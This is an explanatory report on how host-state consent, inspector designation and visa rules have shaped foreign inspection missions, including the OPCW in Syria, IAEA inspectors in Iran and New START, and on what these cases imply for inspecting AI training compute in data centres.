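# Host-State Consent and Visas in Foreign Inspection Missions, and What They Mean for Verifying AI Training Compute

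## Why foreign inspectors depend on the host state

In an on-site inspection, inspectors visit a facility to check that a country is keeping an agreement. They compare what they find with the agreement's rules or with what the government has declared. The country they visit is the host state, and the other government or international organisation that sends them is the inspectorate. Because inspectors work on foreign soil, they need the host's permission several times, so a host that has promised access can still withhold it later.

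In September 2021, Syria refused a visa to one member of a team that the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) was preparing to send to Damascus. The OPCW checks compliance with the global treaty banning chemical weapons, and the team was going to ask about gaps in Syria's declaration of its chemical arsenal. The expert had worked in Syria many times over the previous seven years, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2021). Syria refused the visa even though it had promised in 2013 to cooperate with the OPCW "in the exercise of all its functions", as quoted in the OPCW's *Accession of the Syrian Arab Republic to the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2023). The OPCW replied that Syria had no right to choose the OPCW's experts, and it did not send any of the team. The next full round of talks opened on 30 October 2023,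 after a gap of more than two and a half years, according to the United Nations' *‘Gaps, Inconsistencies and Discrepancies’ Persist in Syria’s Dossier on Dual-Use Chemical Agents*.

Governments that agreed to limit the training of very large AI models might want to send inspectors to each other's data centres. They would then have to ask, as they already do with weapons inspections, whether a promise of access can hold when the host stops cooperating.

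### Territory, treaties and the border

Each state has authority over its own territory, and another state may not exercise its power there in any form unless a rule of international law permits it. The Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of today's World Court, stated this principle in the *Lotus* case of 1927. Sampling a factory's tanks or questioning its engineers on behalf of a foreign government is an exercise of state power, and international organisations need permission for such work too. They normally get it from an access agreement, which is a treaty, protocol or memorandum in which the host promises to admit foreign inspectors.

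Two rules in the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties then apply to the promise. Article 26 requires states to perform in good faith the treaties that bind them, a principle known as *pacta sunt servanda* (agreements must be kept). Article 27 bars a state from using its domestic law to justify a failure to perform. For example, a host may have promised to admit every inspector on an agreed list, while its immigration act lets a minister turn away any foreigner without giving reasons. A minister who refuses a listed inspector may be acting lawfully under that act, but the state has still broken the treaty.

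A treaty obligation to admit inspectors does not by itself get them across the border. The treaty binds the state as a whole, but consular officers, airline staff and border guards decide whether an inspector boards the flight and leaves the airport, and they follow domestic instructions. If they are told to refuse, the inspector cannot enter, even though the inspectorate has a good legal claim. The inspectorate can complain, ask the treaty's other members to penalise the host, or take the matter to the United Nations Security Council, but these measures can work only by getting the host's government to change its mind.

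Treaty members can also run out of penalties. In April 2021 the members of the chemical weapons treaty suspended Syria's right to vote and hold office in the OPCW, after it failed to declare weapons and facilities connected with attacks in 2017. Five months later Syria still refused the visa. A host can also deny that it is in breach. In 2022 Syria's delegate told the Security Council that his country had cooperated fully, and Russia's delegate backed him, according to the United Nations' *Syria’s Declaration on Chemical Weapons Programme Remains Incomplete, Delegates Tell Security Council*.

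Mohamed ElBaradei wrote for the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR, 1999) that no verification system can be stricter than the legal texts on which it rests. He was head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, at the time. How far inspections fall short of what those texts allow depends largely on the host. According to an article in The Foreign Service Journal (2009), a team can expect to find only what the host is willing to show or is unable to hide.

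The fall of Bashar al-Assad's government in December 2024 later allowed a rough before-and-after comparison in Syria, because the treaty and the inspectorate stayed the same. In the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026), the Director-General stated that all of Syria's treaty obligations remained valid regardless of the change of government. Under Assad, the OPCW had verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities that Syria declared, and Syria had amended its declaration 17 times in response to the OPCW's questions, but by September 2023 the OPCW had settled only four of the 24 issues it had raised. The new government let inspectors visit suspected sites and interview former weapons experts. In May 2026 an OPCW team found undeclared chemical munitions, including rockets of the type used in the 2013 attack on Ghouta, a suburb of Damascus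 (UN Geneva, 2026). By then Syria had facilitated 32 visits and provided more than 60,000 pages of documents, according to its delegate in the United Nations' *‘Momentous Discovery’ Marks ‘Major Leap Forward’ in Accountability for Syria’s Chemical Weapons*.

The host's attitude seems to explain most of the difference between the two periods, because the legal duty had not changed. But security had also improved, and the new government was exposing its predecessor's secrets rather than its own. Nor did the government's goodwill guarantee that evidence would be preserved. In January 2026 an OPCW team travelled to a site near Aleppo to examine 75 undeclared cylinders, but Syrian officials told the team that the cylinders were gone. The authorities then said that the cylinders had been removed on 24 December and that a local scrapyard had reportedly destroyed them.

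### The Security Council exception

International law has one general exception to the need for consent. Under Article 25 of the United Nations Charter, member states agree to carry out the Security Council's decisions. Under Chapter VII, the Council may order measures against a state once it finds a threat to the peace, and the Charter's usual protection for domestic affairs does not block those measures. The Council can therefore oblige a state to admit inspectors whom it never agreed to receive, as it did with Iraq in 1991. (One could say that the host consented in advance, by joining the United Nations. That is true, but it gives the host no say over the particular inspection.)

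The exception is narrower in practice. Any of the five permanent members can veto a decision, so the Council is unlikely to impose inspectors on one of them or on a close ally. Even when the Council does act, the host may not comply. Izumi Nakamitsu, the United Nations' disarmament chief, reminded Syria in the same 2022 debate that Security Council resolution 2118 required it to give immediate and unfettered access to all personnel designated by the OPCW, but Syria still did not issue the visa. Unless it authorises armed force, the Council has to rely on the host to let inspectors in, much as a treaty body does.

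### The permissions in order

An inspection needs a series of permissions, and the host can stop it by withholding any one of them.

1. Consent to the agreement. The government first decides whether to accept inspections at all, and on what scale. The United States and the Soviet Union failed at this point when they discussed a complete ban on nuclear tests. They could not agree on the number of on-site inspections, as Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues (2026), in *Negotiating Nuclear Verification*, recount. Their 1963 treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and underwater, left underground tests alone, and relied for checking on national technical means, a state's own tools for watching others from outside, such as satellites.
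2. Acceptance of named inspectors. In the procedure called designation, the inspectorate proposes people by name and the host accepts or rejects them. ElBaradei listed a role for the host in designation among the features that non-proliferation agreements have in common.
3. Visas. Acceptance as an inspector is not a right to cross the border. A visa may come from a different ministry, and each journey may need a new one.
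4. Transport and entry. Inspectors have to land, clear the border with their equipment and reach a site that may be hours from the airport, usually in vehicles that the host provides.
5. Access to the site. Being at a facility is different from being in the right room. At Yongbyon, North Korea's main nuclear complex, American and IAEA personnel could visit only three of the many buildings, according to The Foreign Service Journal. Sometimes the two sides negotiate such limits in advance to protect secrets while still answering the question at issue, an arrangement called managed access.
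6. Cooperation there. Somebody has to unlock doors, produce records and explain them. The OPCW sent a reduced team to Syria in January and April 2023, and because that team could not hold technical consultations with Syrian officials, its results were limited.
7. Continued stay. Long missions need offices, permits and agreements that the host must keep renewing. In September 2021 Syria and its partners extended the agreement that supported the OPCW's mission by three months, and the OPCW complained that such short extensions made it hard to plan.

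A host with something to hide has a reason to refuse inspectors early in this sequence. Barring them from one building shows them which building to suspect. Refusing a visa reveals much less, because the host might be protecting a secret, holding a grudge against one expert or reacting to an unrelated dispute. ElBaradei argued that reluctance to cooperate gives other states a timely warning of possible cheating. A visa refusal does give that warning, but other states learn little from it about what the host may be hiding or where.

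Hosts also deny or restrict access in different ways. A host may refuse explicitly, on a definite date and usually by letter. It may delay by not answering. The OPCW asked Syria three times in July and August 2021 for a visa for the officer who was to take over its Damascus command post, received no reply, and had none of its own staff there from 11 August until 1 September. A host may also set conditions, as Syria did in 2022 when it agreed to talks provided that the OPCW left out its lead technical expert. Or it may withdraw access it had already granted, as Russia did in August 2022 when it removed its nuclear bases from American inspection under the New START treaty.

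What an inspectorate can prove depends on whether the host state refuses a visit, delays it, attaches conditions or withdraws its consent later. The inspectorate can show other governments a refusal the same day. If the host delays, the inspectorate has to decide when silence has become a breach, and the host can always answer the day before the complaint is filed. Conditions are more awkward still, because an inspectorate that rejects them appears to have cancelled the visit itself. If the host withdraws consent after inspectors have arrived, the inspectorate still knows what they saw before they left, though that knowledge goes out of date.

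### Three kinds of inspectorate

Who sends the inspectors affects what a host state loses by shutting them out. Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre keeps a database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, used it to sort inspectorates into three kinds. Most often the parties inspect each other, as the United States and the Soviet Union did under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987. Other treaties create a new body, as the Chemical Weapons Convention created the OPCW. The rest use an existing organisation, as the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 did with the IAEA, founded in 1957.

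The number of parties largely predicts whether a treaty uses mutual inspection or inspectors from an institution, new or existing. Bilateral treaties use mutual inspection 95% of the time and institutional inspectors 4.9% of the time. For multilateral treaties, the institutional share is 47.4%. One reason is that mutual inspection happens between pairs of states, and two states form one pair while a hundred form 4,950. Andersson Sundén and colleagues add that a neutral secretariat's findings are harder to dismiss as politically motivated. Russia's delegate still dismissed such findings in the 2022 debate on Syria, when he called the OPCW's investigation team an illegitimate structure.

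Under mutual inspection, each government is both host and sender, so a government that closes its sites can expect to lose access to the other side's. An international body has no territory to close in return, but it can use remote monitoring, meaning cameras, seals and sensors that stay at a site between visits. Institutional inspectorates do so at eight to nine times the rate of mutual inspectorates. Remote monitoring spares the host some visits, though people still have to install and service the equipment. Bilateral treaties more often protect observation from outside the host state. All ten clauses in the database that forbid interference with national technical means are in bilateral treaties, as are all seven bans on concealment.

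These percentages deserve some caution because they come from only 33 treaties, and mechanisms from the same treaty are hardly independent. More importantly, the percentages cover only what governments agreed to on paper, which is the first permission in the sequence. They don't show how often hosts granted the other six.

### Training compute and why states might check it

An AI model like those behind today's chatbots is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which a developer adjusts by running huge amounts of text and other data through them. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in that process, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). For common designs, it is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, which are the word fragments that make up the data. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens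 therefore takes about 9 × 10^24 FLOP. AI chips are processors that carry out many such operations at once. One chip sustaining 400 trillion operations a second, a plausible rate for Nvidia's H100 of 2022, would need about 700 years to train this model. With 10,000 chips, training would take about 26 days if no time were lost to coordination. Developers therefore train large models in data centres, which supply thousands of chips with power, cooling and fast connections.

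More training compute has tended to produce more capable models, though better methods also let developers do more with the same amount. Regulators already use training compute as a rough marker of capability. The European Union's AI Act of 2024, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. If two rival states agreed to cap or report training runs above a threshold like this, each would want evidence that the other was complying, since a state that cheated might gain a military or commercial lead. Satellites can show a large building and its power lines but not what the chips inside are calculating, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that the same cluster can train medical models and cyberweapons. Some proposals for AI verification therefore include visits by inspectors, who would need the host government to let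 them into the country and the data centre.

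## Accepting inspectors and issuing visas

Even when a treaty promises access to inspectors in general, the host state admits each inspector individually, under two separate duties. The first concerns designation, which determines whether a named person may work as an inspector on the host's territory. Once a person is designated, the second duty requires the host to issue the visa and any other documents they need to enter and stay.

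Host states care who the inspectors are because they give up much of their control over anyone they accept. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* (the Verification Annex) gives inspectors the personal inviolability of diplomats, which rules out arrest. The host may not open their papers, and their immunity for official acts, which only the OPCW's Director-General can waive, continues after they go home. A government that suspects an inspector of spying therefore has its best chance to act before the inspector arrives. The right to object to an inspector has a legitimate purpose, but drafters must keep a host from using it to stop the inspection altogether.

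### The rules in four agreements

Negotiators have written these duties in different ways. The IAEA's standard safeguards agreement, INFCIRC/153, dates from the early 1970s and is the template for states that joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons. States can add the Additional Protocol, a 1997 model that widened the IAEA's access after Iraq hid a weapons programme from it. The U.S. State Department's *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement* (2002) explains the American version article by article. The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) sets out the duties in its Verification Annex. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 does so in a protocol, whose text appears in the Government of Canada's *Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty Implementation Act* (1998). The test-ban treaty is not yet in force, so nobody has tried its rules on an unwilling host.

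| | INFCIRC/153 | Additional Protocol | CWC Verification Annex | Test-ban protocol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may object | The state where the inspector would work | The state where the inspector would work | Any member, for places under its jurisdiction or control | Any member, for places under its jurisdiction or control |
| Time for the first answer | 30 days after receiving the proposal | Three months after notice that the IAEA's Board has approved the inspector | 30 days after acknowledging the list | 30 days after acknowledging the list |
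| Reasons | No duty to give any | No duty to give any | Optional | Optional |
| Effect of silence | No designation | Designation after three months | Designation after 30 days | Acceptance after 30 days |
| Objection after acceptance | At any time | At any time | At any time, with effect 30 days later, but not against a team for an inspection already notified | At any time, with effect 30 days later, but not against a team for an inspection already notified |
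| Visas due | "As quickly as possible" | Within one month of a request | Within 30 days of acknowledging the list | Within 48 hours of an application, or on arrival |
| Length of visa | No minimum | At least one year, with renewals to cover the designation | At least two years, multiple entry | As long as the inspection needs |
| After a refusal | The IAEA proposes someone else; repeated refusals that impede inspections go to its Board | The underlying safeguards agreement's procedure applies | The OPCW proposes others as necessary; if refusals hamper its work, the matter goes to its Executive Council | If refusals hamper inspections, the matter goes to the Executive Council |

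The rule for when a state doesn't reply probably matters most in practice. Under INFCIRC/153, the IAEA may designate only officials whom the state has accepted, so a host that never replies misses a deadline but still keeps the inspector out. This arrangement predates the Non-Proliferation Treaty, as a 1961 IAEA document on inspectors already included the 30-day reply deadline and the duty to propose someone else. Under the Additional Protocol and the CWC, silence counts as acceptance, so a host that wants to exclude someone must refuse in writing, which gives the inspectorate a dated record. The State Department describes the protocol's rules as an improvement and adds that the United States had voluntarily followed similar ones for several years.

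A host can also easily delay inspections without breaking the rules of INFCIRC/153. It has 30 days to respond to each inspector the IAEA proposes, and if it refuses, the IAEA must propose an alternative, which gives the host another 30 days. A host that refuses three inspectors in a row, each on the thirtieth day, can take 90 days without missing a deadline. The text does not specify how many refusals count as "repeated" and go to the Board. The IAEA can limit the delay by having many inspectors accepted at once, so that one rejection does not stop a visit. This works for routine tasks that many inspectors can do, but less well when only a few people have the knowledge a site requires.

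Under the CWC and the test-ban protocol, a host also may not ask for the removal of anyone on the team for an announced inspection. If a host objects on 1 March to an inspector it accepted years ago, the objection does not take effect until 31 March. If the OPCW then announces an inspection on 10 March with that inspector on the team, the host has to admit the whole team. According to the American government's analysis of the test-ban protocol, reproduced in FAS's *On-Site Inspections*, the rule is meant to prevent a state about to face an inspection from using objections to delay or block it. INFCIRC/153 has no equivalent, although the IAEA's notice of an inspection includes the inspectors' names.

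A host could also reject so many people that too few remain. The CWC and the test-ban protocol therefore require each state to accept enough inspectors for teams to be available. Neither sets a minimum number or requires the host to explain its choices. In both, the remedy is referral to the Executive Council, a committee of member governments. The IAEA can similarly refer the matter to its Board. These bodies can criticise the host, negotiate with it or propose penalties. None of the four agreements lets the inspectorate send a rejected inspector anyway.

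If one CWC member has a facility on another member's territory, the inspectors need acceptance from both governments. The test-ban protocol also covers a member's facility on the territory of a state that never joined the treaty. The member must then take "all necessary measures" to get the inspectors in and, if it fails, show that it took them. According to the analysis that FAS reproduces, the negotiators generally had military bases and other government facilities in mind and did not mean the rule to cover private companies' property.

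Objections to inspectors' nationality are common enough that some lawmakers have made them automatic. The U.S. Code's *IAEA inspections and visits* bars nationals of countries that the U.S. government lists as supporters of terrorism from inspecting in the United States under the Additional Protocol. The test-ban protocol keeps nationals of both the accusing and the accused state off the inspection team. These rules are crude because they exclude people who have done nothing wrong. But they are set in advance and apply to everyone, so a government can't invent them in response to a particular expert's awkward question.

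The visa clauses cover the period between the host's acceptance of inspectors and their arrival. Under the CWC, the host issues a two-year, multiple-entry visa soon after it receives the list of names, which should settle inspectors' right to enter long before any dispute about a particular site. The test-ban protocol sets a faster timetable because its inspections follow a suspected explosion. A team of up to 40 people has to start work within 72 hours of landing and may stay no more than 130 days in total. The protocol also lets states issue visas "in accordance with [their] national procedures". A reluctant host could cite that wording to justify a delay, but the same paragraph contains the 48-hour deadline, which national procedures have to meet.

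### Syria and the lead technical expert

Syria's refusal in 2021 strained this kind of rule for more than two years. The expert it refused belonged to the Declaration Assessment Team, which the OPCW's Director-General created after several governments questioned whether Syria had declared its whole arsenal. The Director-General told the Executive Council of his plan to create the team on 11 April 2014 (OPCW, 2023). Over the next seven years, the team held 24 rounds of consultations with Syrian officials. One question still open in 2021 concerned a plant that Syria had declared as never having produced or weaponised chemical agents (OPCW, 2021). The OPCW disagreed and wanted Syria to declare the types and quantities of nerve agent involved.

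The OPCW proposed a 25th round for May 2021, but Syria replied only in August, suggesting October, according to al-bab's *Syria escalates non-cooperation over chemical weapons*. The two sides agreed on 11 to 27 October. The United Nations' *Syria’s Declaration of Compliance Still Not in Accordance with Chemical Weapons Convention* records that Syria confirmed on 23 September that it would not give the expert a visa. Fernando Arias, the OPCW's Director-General, said that he would not send a team unless all its members got visas, according to an AFP report on SpaceWar. He offered instead to receive a Syrian delegation in The Hague for three or four days, but insisted that this could not replace a full visit.

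Bassam Sabbagh, Syria's delegate, defended the refusal in the Security Council that October. He argued that Syria grants visas to all international organisations under its own sovereign procedures, and that it had given one to every team member except this expert, whom he called "non-objective" and easy to replace. He said that one missing person should not affect a team's work, and added that the Declaration Assessment Team existed to help Syria present its declaration, not to investigate.

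The OPCW maintained that Syria had no say over the team, and Ireland's delegate told the Security Council that the refusal was contrary to resolution 2118, the Council's 2013 decision on Syria's chemical weapons. According to the United Nations, its disarmament chief, Nakamitsu, cited Article VII(7) of the CWC in the 2022 debate, which obliges members to cooperate with the OPCW. She also cited the paragraph of resolution 2118 that requires Syria to allow unfettered access and accept the personnel the OPCW designates.

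Sabbagh's point about sovereign procedures is weak, because a state cannot use its own visa law to excuse a breach of a treaty. His point about the team's role has some merit, because the Verification Annex requires states to issue visas to people who come to carry out inspections, and a team sent to discuss a declaration arguably falls outside that duty. That may be why Nakamitsu relied on the general duty to cooperate and on the Security Council. The annex would also have helped Syria because it lets any member object to any inspector at any time without giving a reason. The OPCW's claim that Syria had no say over the team therefore goes beyond the ordinary rules of the CWC.

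Resolution 2118 required Syria to accept designated personnel, which conflicts with a right to reject them. Under Article 103 of the United Nations Charter, obligations under the Charter, including the duty to carry out the Security Council's decisions, prevail over those in other treaties. The OPCW therefore had the better legal case, but much of it depended on a resolution that applied only to Syria. An ordinary CWC member that objected to one expert in writing and waited 30 days would be within its rights, unless the refusal left the OPCW unable to do its work.

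Syria's later conduct also undercut its visa argument. In 2022 the OPCW proposed a smaller round of talks in Beirut, where the expert would not need a Syrian visa. Syria still made the expert's exclusion a condition of attending, so it evidently objected to the expert's participation, not just to letting the expert into Syria. The expert may have been biased, but Syria gave the Council no evidence of that in October 2021, and its complaints went well beyond one team member. In a statement to the OPCW (2021) that July, Syria had accused the Director-General and some of his staff of providing "ammunition to those who would fire at Syria". Syria might soon have objected to a replacement who asked the same questions.

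Since they could not meet, the OPCW and Syria exchanged letters. The OPCW proposed this in a note of 20 May 2022, and Syria's foreign minister agreed on 31 May, while accepting that letters could not replace consultations. Mexico's delegate hoped that the correspondence would at least build some trust. But a government can take weeks over each letter and have its lawyers check every word, and an inspector who receives an evasive reply cannot immediately ask a follow-up question or request the original document. The British delegate told the Council that the open issues included several hundred tonnes of chemical agents that the OPCW could not locate.

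Access returned in stages in 2023. According to the United Nations, Syria's delegate said that the team had visited Damascus twice that year, and that Syria had given it access to certain sites and helped it collect samples and interview witnesses. The OPCW viewed the visits less favourably than Syria did, because its reduced team had held no technical consultations. Senior Syrian and OPCW officials then met in Beirut at the end of June. The 25th round took place from 30 October to 5 November 2023, about 32 months after the 24th.

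The number of open issues is a rough measure of what Syria conceded in that time. It was 20 in October 2021, according to France's delegate, and still 20 in September 2023, a few weeks before the talks resumed.

After Assad's fall, the new government admitted inspectors under the same rules. Arias travelled to Damascus in February 2025 and spoke of "a reset" after eleven years of obstruction, according to Global Issues' *Syria* (2025). Later that year, the OPCW dealt with both officials in Syria and Qatar's mission in The Hague, which acted on Syria's behalf (OPCW, 2025).

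### A refusal aimed at the mandate

Two years before the dispute over the Declaration Assessment Team, Syria turned away another OPCW official on different grounds. In June 2018 the CWC's members voted to let the OPCW name those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. Until then its Fact-Finding Mission could determine only whether an attack had taken place. The OPCW set up the Investigation and Identification Team, led by Santiago Oñate Laborde, to do the new work. Syria refused him a visa in May 2019, as al-bab's *Syria refuses visa for chemical weapons investigation chief* (2019) reported. Faisal Mekdad, then deputy foreign minister, wrote to the OPCW that Syria did not recognise the team. The OPCW asked Syria to reconsider and offered to talk in The Hague.

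Syria held that the OPCW had no power to create such a team, and made no complaint about Oñate's record or nationality. Other governments shared Syria's view. China's delegate, for example, told the Security Council in 2021 that the team exceeded the scope of the CWC. Designation rules cannot resolve a dispute of this kind, because they only settle who should do a job that both sides have already accepted. Syria could have rejected any other nominee for the same reason.

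The team did much of its work from outside Syria. Its investigators could interview witnesses who had left the country, have laboratories analyse samples and remnants of munitions, and study satellite images and flight data. In April 2020 they reported reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had carried out three attacks on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017, two of them with the nerve agent sarin. By October 2021 they had attributed four attacks to the government. The Ltamenah findings led the CWC's members to set Syria a 90-day deadline to declare the weapons and facilities involved. When Syria missed it, the members voted by 87 to 15 to suspend its rights, the first such penalty in the OPCW's history.

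A government thus kept the investigators out and still faced consequences for their findings. This was possible partly because they were investigating attacks. An attack on a town leaves survivors, craters, fragments and video, and some of this evidence reaches other countries. A secret stockpile leaves much less evidence, and the people who know about it mostly work for the government. The Declaration Assessment Team needed those officials and their records, so Syria could delay its work very effectively by excluding one person.

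The investigators did lose some physical evidence because Syria excluded them. They wanted to take two gas cylinders from the suspected 2018 chlorine attack on Douma to the OPCW's headquarters, but Syria would not let the cylinders leave the country. The OPCW had them sealed in containers and told Syria not to move them without its written consent. In July 2021 Syria announced that an Israeli air strike had destroyed them a month earlier. The strike had hit a site 60 kilometres from where the cylinders should have been, according to al-bab, and Syria did not explain the move. The team still concluded in January 2023 that Syrian forces had carried out the Douma attack.

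Al-bab argues that the suspension made Syria less cooperative, and the dates are consistent with this. The vote was in April 2021, Syria did not answer the OPCW's proposal for May, and the visa refusal followed in September. But Syria had refused Oñate two years before any penalty, so the suspension can explain only part of its behaviour.

### Iran's withdrawal of experienced inspectors

Syria's legal position was doubtful in both of these disputes. Iran, by contrast, obstructed the IAEA in 2023 by using a right that the IAEA acknowledged. On 16 September Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's Director General, announced that Iran had withdrawn the designation of several experienced inspectors, shortly after withdrawing another's. They specialized in enrichment, which raises the share of fissile uranium and can make either reactor fuel or bomb material. Iran was then enriching uranium to 60%, close to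 weapons grade. Grossi said Iran had removed about a third of the core group of the IAEA's most experienced inspectors for the country.

Grossi conceded that Iran's safeguards agreement formally allowed this. The agreement is based on INFCIRC/153, which lets a state object to an inspector "at any other time" after designation and requires the Director General to then withdraw the name and propose another. He complained about how Iran had used the right, which he said directly and seriously affected the IAEA's ability to do its work. Iran's foreign ministry presented the decision as a response to the United States, Britain, France and Germany, which it accused of exploiting the IAEA's Board for political purposes. By that account, Iran acted against the inspectors because of what other governments had done.

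Iran had used the same right before. In January 2007, a few weeks after the Security Council first imposed sanctions over its enrichment work, it barred 38 inspectors, and in June 2010 it barred two more whom it accused of false reporting. The IAEA protested in such cases but carried on with the inspectors it had left. That response makes sense for an organisation that has to keep track of nuclear material every month, but it also meant that Iran could remove inspectors with few immediate consequences.

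The loss of experienced inspectors is hard to measure because the number of inspections may not fall. A less experienced inspector can count the same containers and check the same seals, but may miss changes to a plant. In January 2023, for example, inspectors on an unannounced visit to Iran's underground plant at Fordow found that two groups of centrifuges were connected in a way substantially different from what Iran had declared. An inspector who knows how the pipes looked last year can spot such a change more easily, and passing a file to a successor only partly replaces that knowledge.

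INFCIRC/153 deals poorly with this kind of loss. Its remedy applies to the "repeated refusal" of inspectors where this would impede inspections, and Iran could answer that it still accepted plenty of inspectors and that inspections were continuing. The CWC's wording is a little wider. It allows a referral when refusals leave too few inspectors or "otherwise" hamper the organisation's work, which could cover a loss of expertise. Even so, the inspectorate would have to persuade member governments that the absence of a few named people did real harm, without knowing what those people would have found.

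The IAEA kept asking Iran to reverse the decision, and in November 2024 Iran agreed to consider accepting four other experienced inspectors. Larger disputes have since overshadowed this one. According to The Hitavada's *Inspectors will visit Iran’s nuclear sites*, Grossi insisted in June 2026 that inspections in Iran would go ahead, while Tehran denied that any were scheduled at the sites the United States had bombed.

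### The Jenin team that never left Geneva

A host can also contest a team's composition, mandate and methods all at once. In April 2002, after heavy fighting between Israeli forces and Palestinian militants in the Jenin refugee camp in the West Bank, United Nations Secretary-General Kofi Annan proposed sending a fact-finding team. Israel first said it would cooperate, and the Security Council welcomed the initiative in resolution 1405. Annan chose Martti Ahtisaari, a former president of Finland; Sadako Ogata, a former head of the UN refugee agency; and Cornelio Sommaruga, a former head of the International Committee of the Red Cross.

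Israel then objected that the team had too little military and counter-terrorism expertise. It also wanted to choose which of its officials would testify and to limit what the team could examine and conclude. The team waited in Geneva while diplomats discussed these points, and in early May Annan disbanded it. The Council had welcomed the mission but had not ordered Israel to admit it, and no treaty gave Israel a deadline for its objections. Each concession could lead to another request, while the camp the team wanted to examine was changing daily.

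The General Assembly then asked Annan for a report based on the available information. He published it in August 2002 without anyone from the team having visited Jenin. It put confirmed Palestinian deaths at 52 or more, far below the roughly 500 that Palestinian officials had first given. As with the attacks in Syria, outsiders could establish a good deal about a public event, but less about disputed details such as how particular civilians had died, because these depended on Israeli military records and early access to the site.

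### Replacing the expert or refusing to go

When a host rejects an inspector, the inspectorate must decide whether to propose someone else. The agreements generally favour doing so. INFCIRC/153 requires the IAEA to offer another name, and under the CWC the OPCW is expected to make further proposals as necessary. A replacement gets a team into the country while the evidence is still there and deprives the host of an excuse. If the objection was sincere, replacing the inspector may also improve cooperation.

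When an inspectorate replaces its most effective inspector to satisfy the host, it loses more than that person's knowledge. The host then has a reason to try again with the next one. Some of the other inspectors may hesitate to press an official for a document if doing so is likely to lose them their posting. The host has also partly selected the team, so other governments will trust the team's favourable findings less. A single replacement does little of this harm, but it builds up over a series of them, each of which looks too minor to dispute.

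Refusing to go protects the inspectorate's control over its own teams, but it can also give the host what it wants. Syria avoided a full round of questioning for more than two years while telling the Security Council that it had granted visas to everyone but one person. A government that had not followed the dispute closely could easily have thought the OPCW was being unreasonable. It is uncertain how much the OPCW lost by staying away, because the first 24 rounds had settled only a handful of the issues the team had raised, and a 25th with the same officials might have achieved little.

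The better choice depends partly on how much information a missed visit would lose. In Iran, centrifuges were producing enriched uranium every day, and a gap in the record would have been difficult to fill afterwards, so the IAEA was probably right to stay with a weaker team. In Syria, the questions mostly concerned a programme from years earlier, so waiting was less risky for the OPCW, although documents can disappear and witnesses can die or leave. The choice also depends on how rare the rejected person's skills are. An inspectorate with five people who know a subject equally well loses little by replacing one, and the host gains little by objecting.

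An inspectorate that refuses to go needs to be able to keep refusing. Arias said in October 2021 that no team would travel without visas for all its members. About fifteen months later, the OPCW sent a reduced team. By then it had already suffered most of the harm of staying away, and it still had to work without the full team it had insisted on.

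## Reciprocal inspections and barriers to travel

Syria lost no access of its own by refusing the OPCW's expert. Two states that inspect each other have more reason to keep their sites open, even if neither a court nor the Security Council will force them to, because each wants its own inspectors admitted.

This reciprocity depends on each government valuing its own inspections more than it minds hosting the other side's. It also depends on each being able to carry out its inspections, because a government whose inspectors cannot reach the other country must host inspections and gets nothing in return. Russia made this complaint in August 2022, when it stopped allowing American inspections of its nuclear bases under New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons.

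### How New START admitted inspectors

The United States and Russia signed New START in 2010, and it took effect in February 2011. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers. To check this, each side could make 18 inspections a year on the other's territory. According to the U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025), up to ten of these could include a warhead count at a missile or submarine base. The host declared how many warheads each deployed missile at the base carried, and the inspectors then picked one missile and counted its warheads.

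The host had to make its declaration before it knew which missile the inspectors would pick, so a false figure was risky. Suppose one missile in ten carried an undeclared extra warhead. Inspectors choosing at random would have a 10% chance of finding one on each visit, and about a 65% chance over ten visits (1 − 0.9^10).

The treaty's *Annex on Inspection Activities* made it hard to exclude inspectors. Each side proposed a list of inspectors, and the other agreed or objected to each name. Once a host had agreed to an inspector, it could have that person removed only for a criminal indictment or conviction, a past expulsion, or a breach of the inspection rules. Under a rule like this, Iran could not have dropped the IAEA's enrichment specialists just because it was angry with Western governments. A host could still reject aircrew at any time just by finding them unacceptable.

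Both governments issued visas to inspectors and aircrew in advance, so the host did not have to make a new decision for every trip. Each also gave the other's inspection aeroplanes standing diplomatic clearance numbers, which are long-term permissions to enter its airspace. The host then had to approve the flight plan in time for the team to arrive on schedule. Within four hours of landing, the team named the site it wanted to see.

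These rules bound only the United States and Russia. A Russian aeroplane flying west to America crosses several other countries, and none of them had promised to let it through. (Under the earlier Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, some inspectors lived beside a factory in the other country, so at least that part of the checking did not need a flight each time.)

The arrangement worked well for nine years. The two sides had carried out 328 inspections by February 2023, according to *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023) in the *American Journal of International Law*. All of them took place before the pandemic stopped inspections in March 2020. The treaty allowed 324 inspections in its first nine years, so both governments must have used nearly all of their allowance. They kept this up through Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014 and the sanctions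 that followed, which suggests that reciprocity can survive considerable hostility.

### From the pandemic pause to expiry

In March 2020 the United States and Russia agreed to pause inspections because of COVID-19. Russia had last announced an inspection in the United States on 25 February, according to the U.S. State Department's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023). The Arms Control Association, a Washington research group, reported that talks on restarting inspections began in mid-2021 but reached no agreement. The pause made Russia's refusal in 2022 less conspicuous, because Russia only had to decline to restart inspections rather than turn away a team in the middle of a regular programme.

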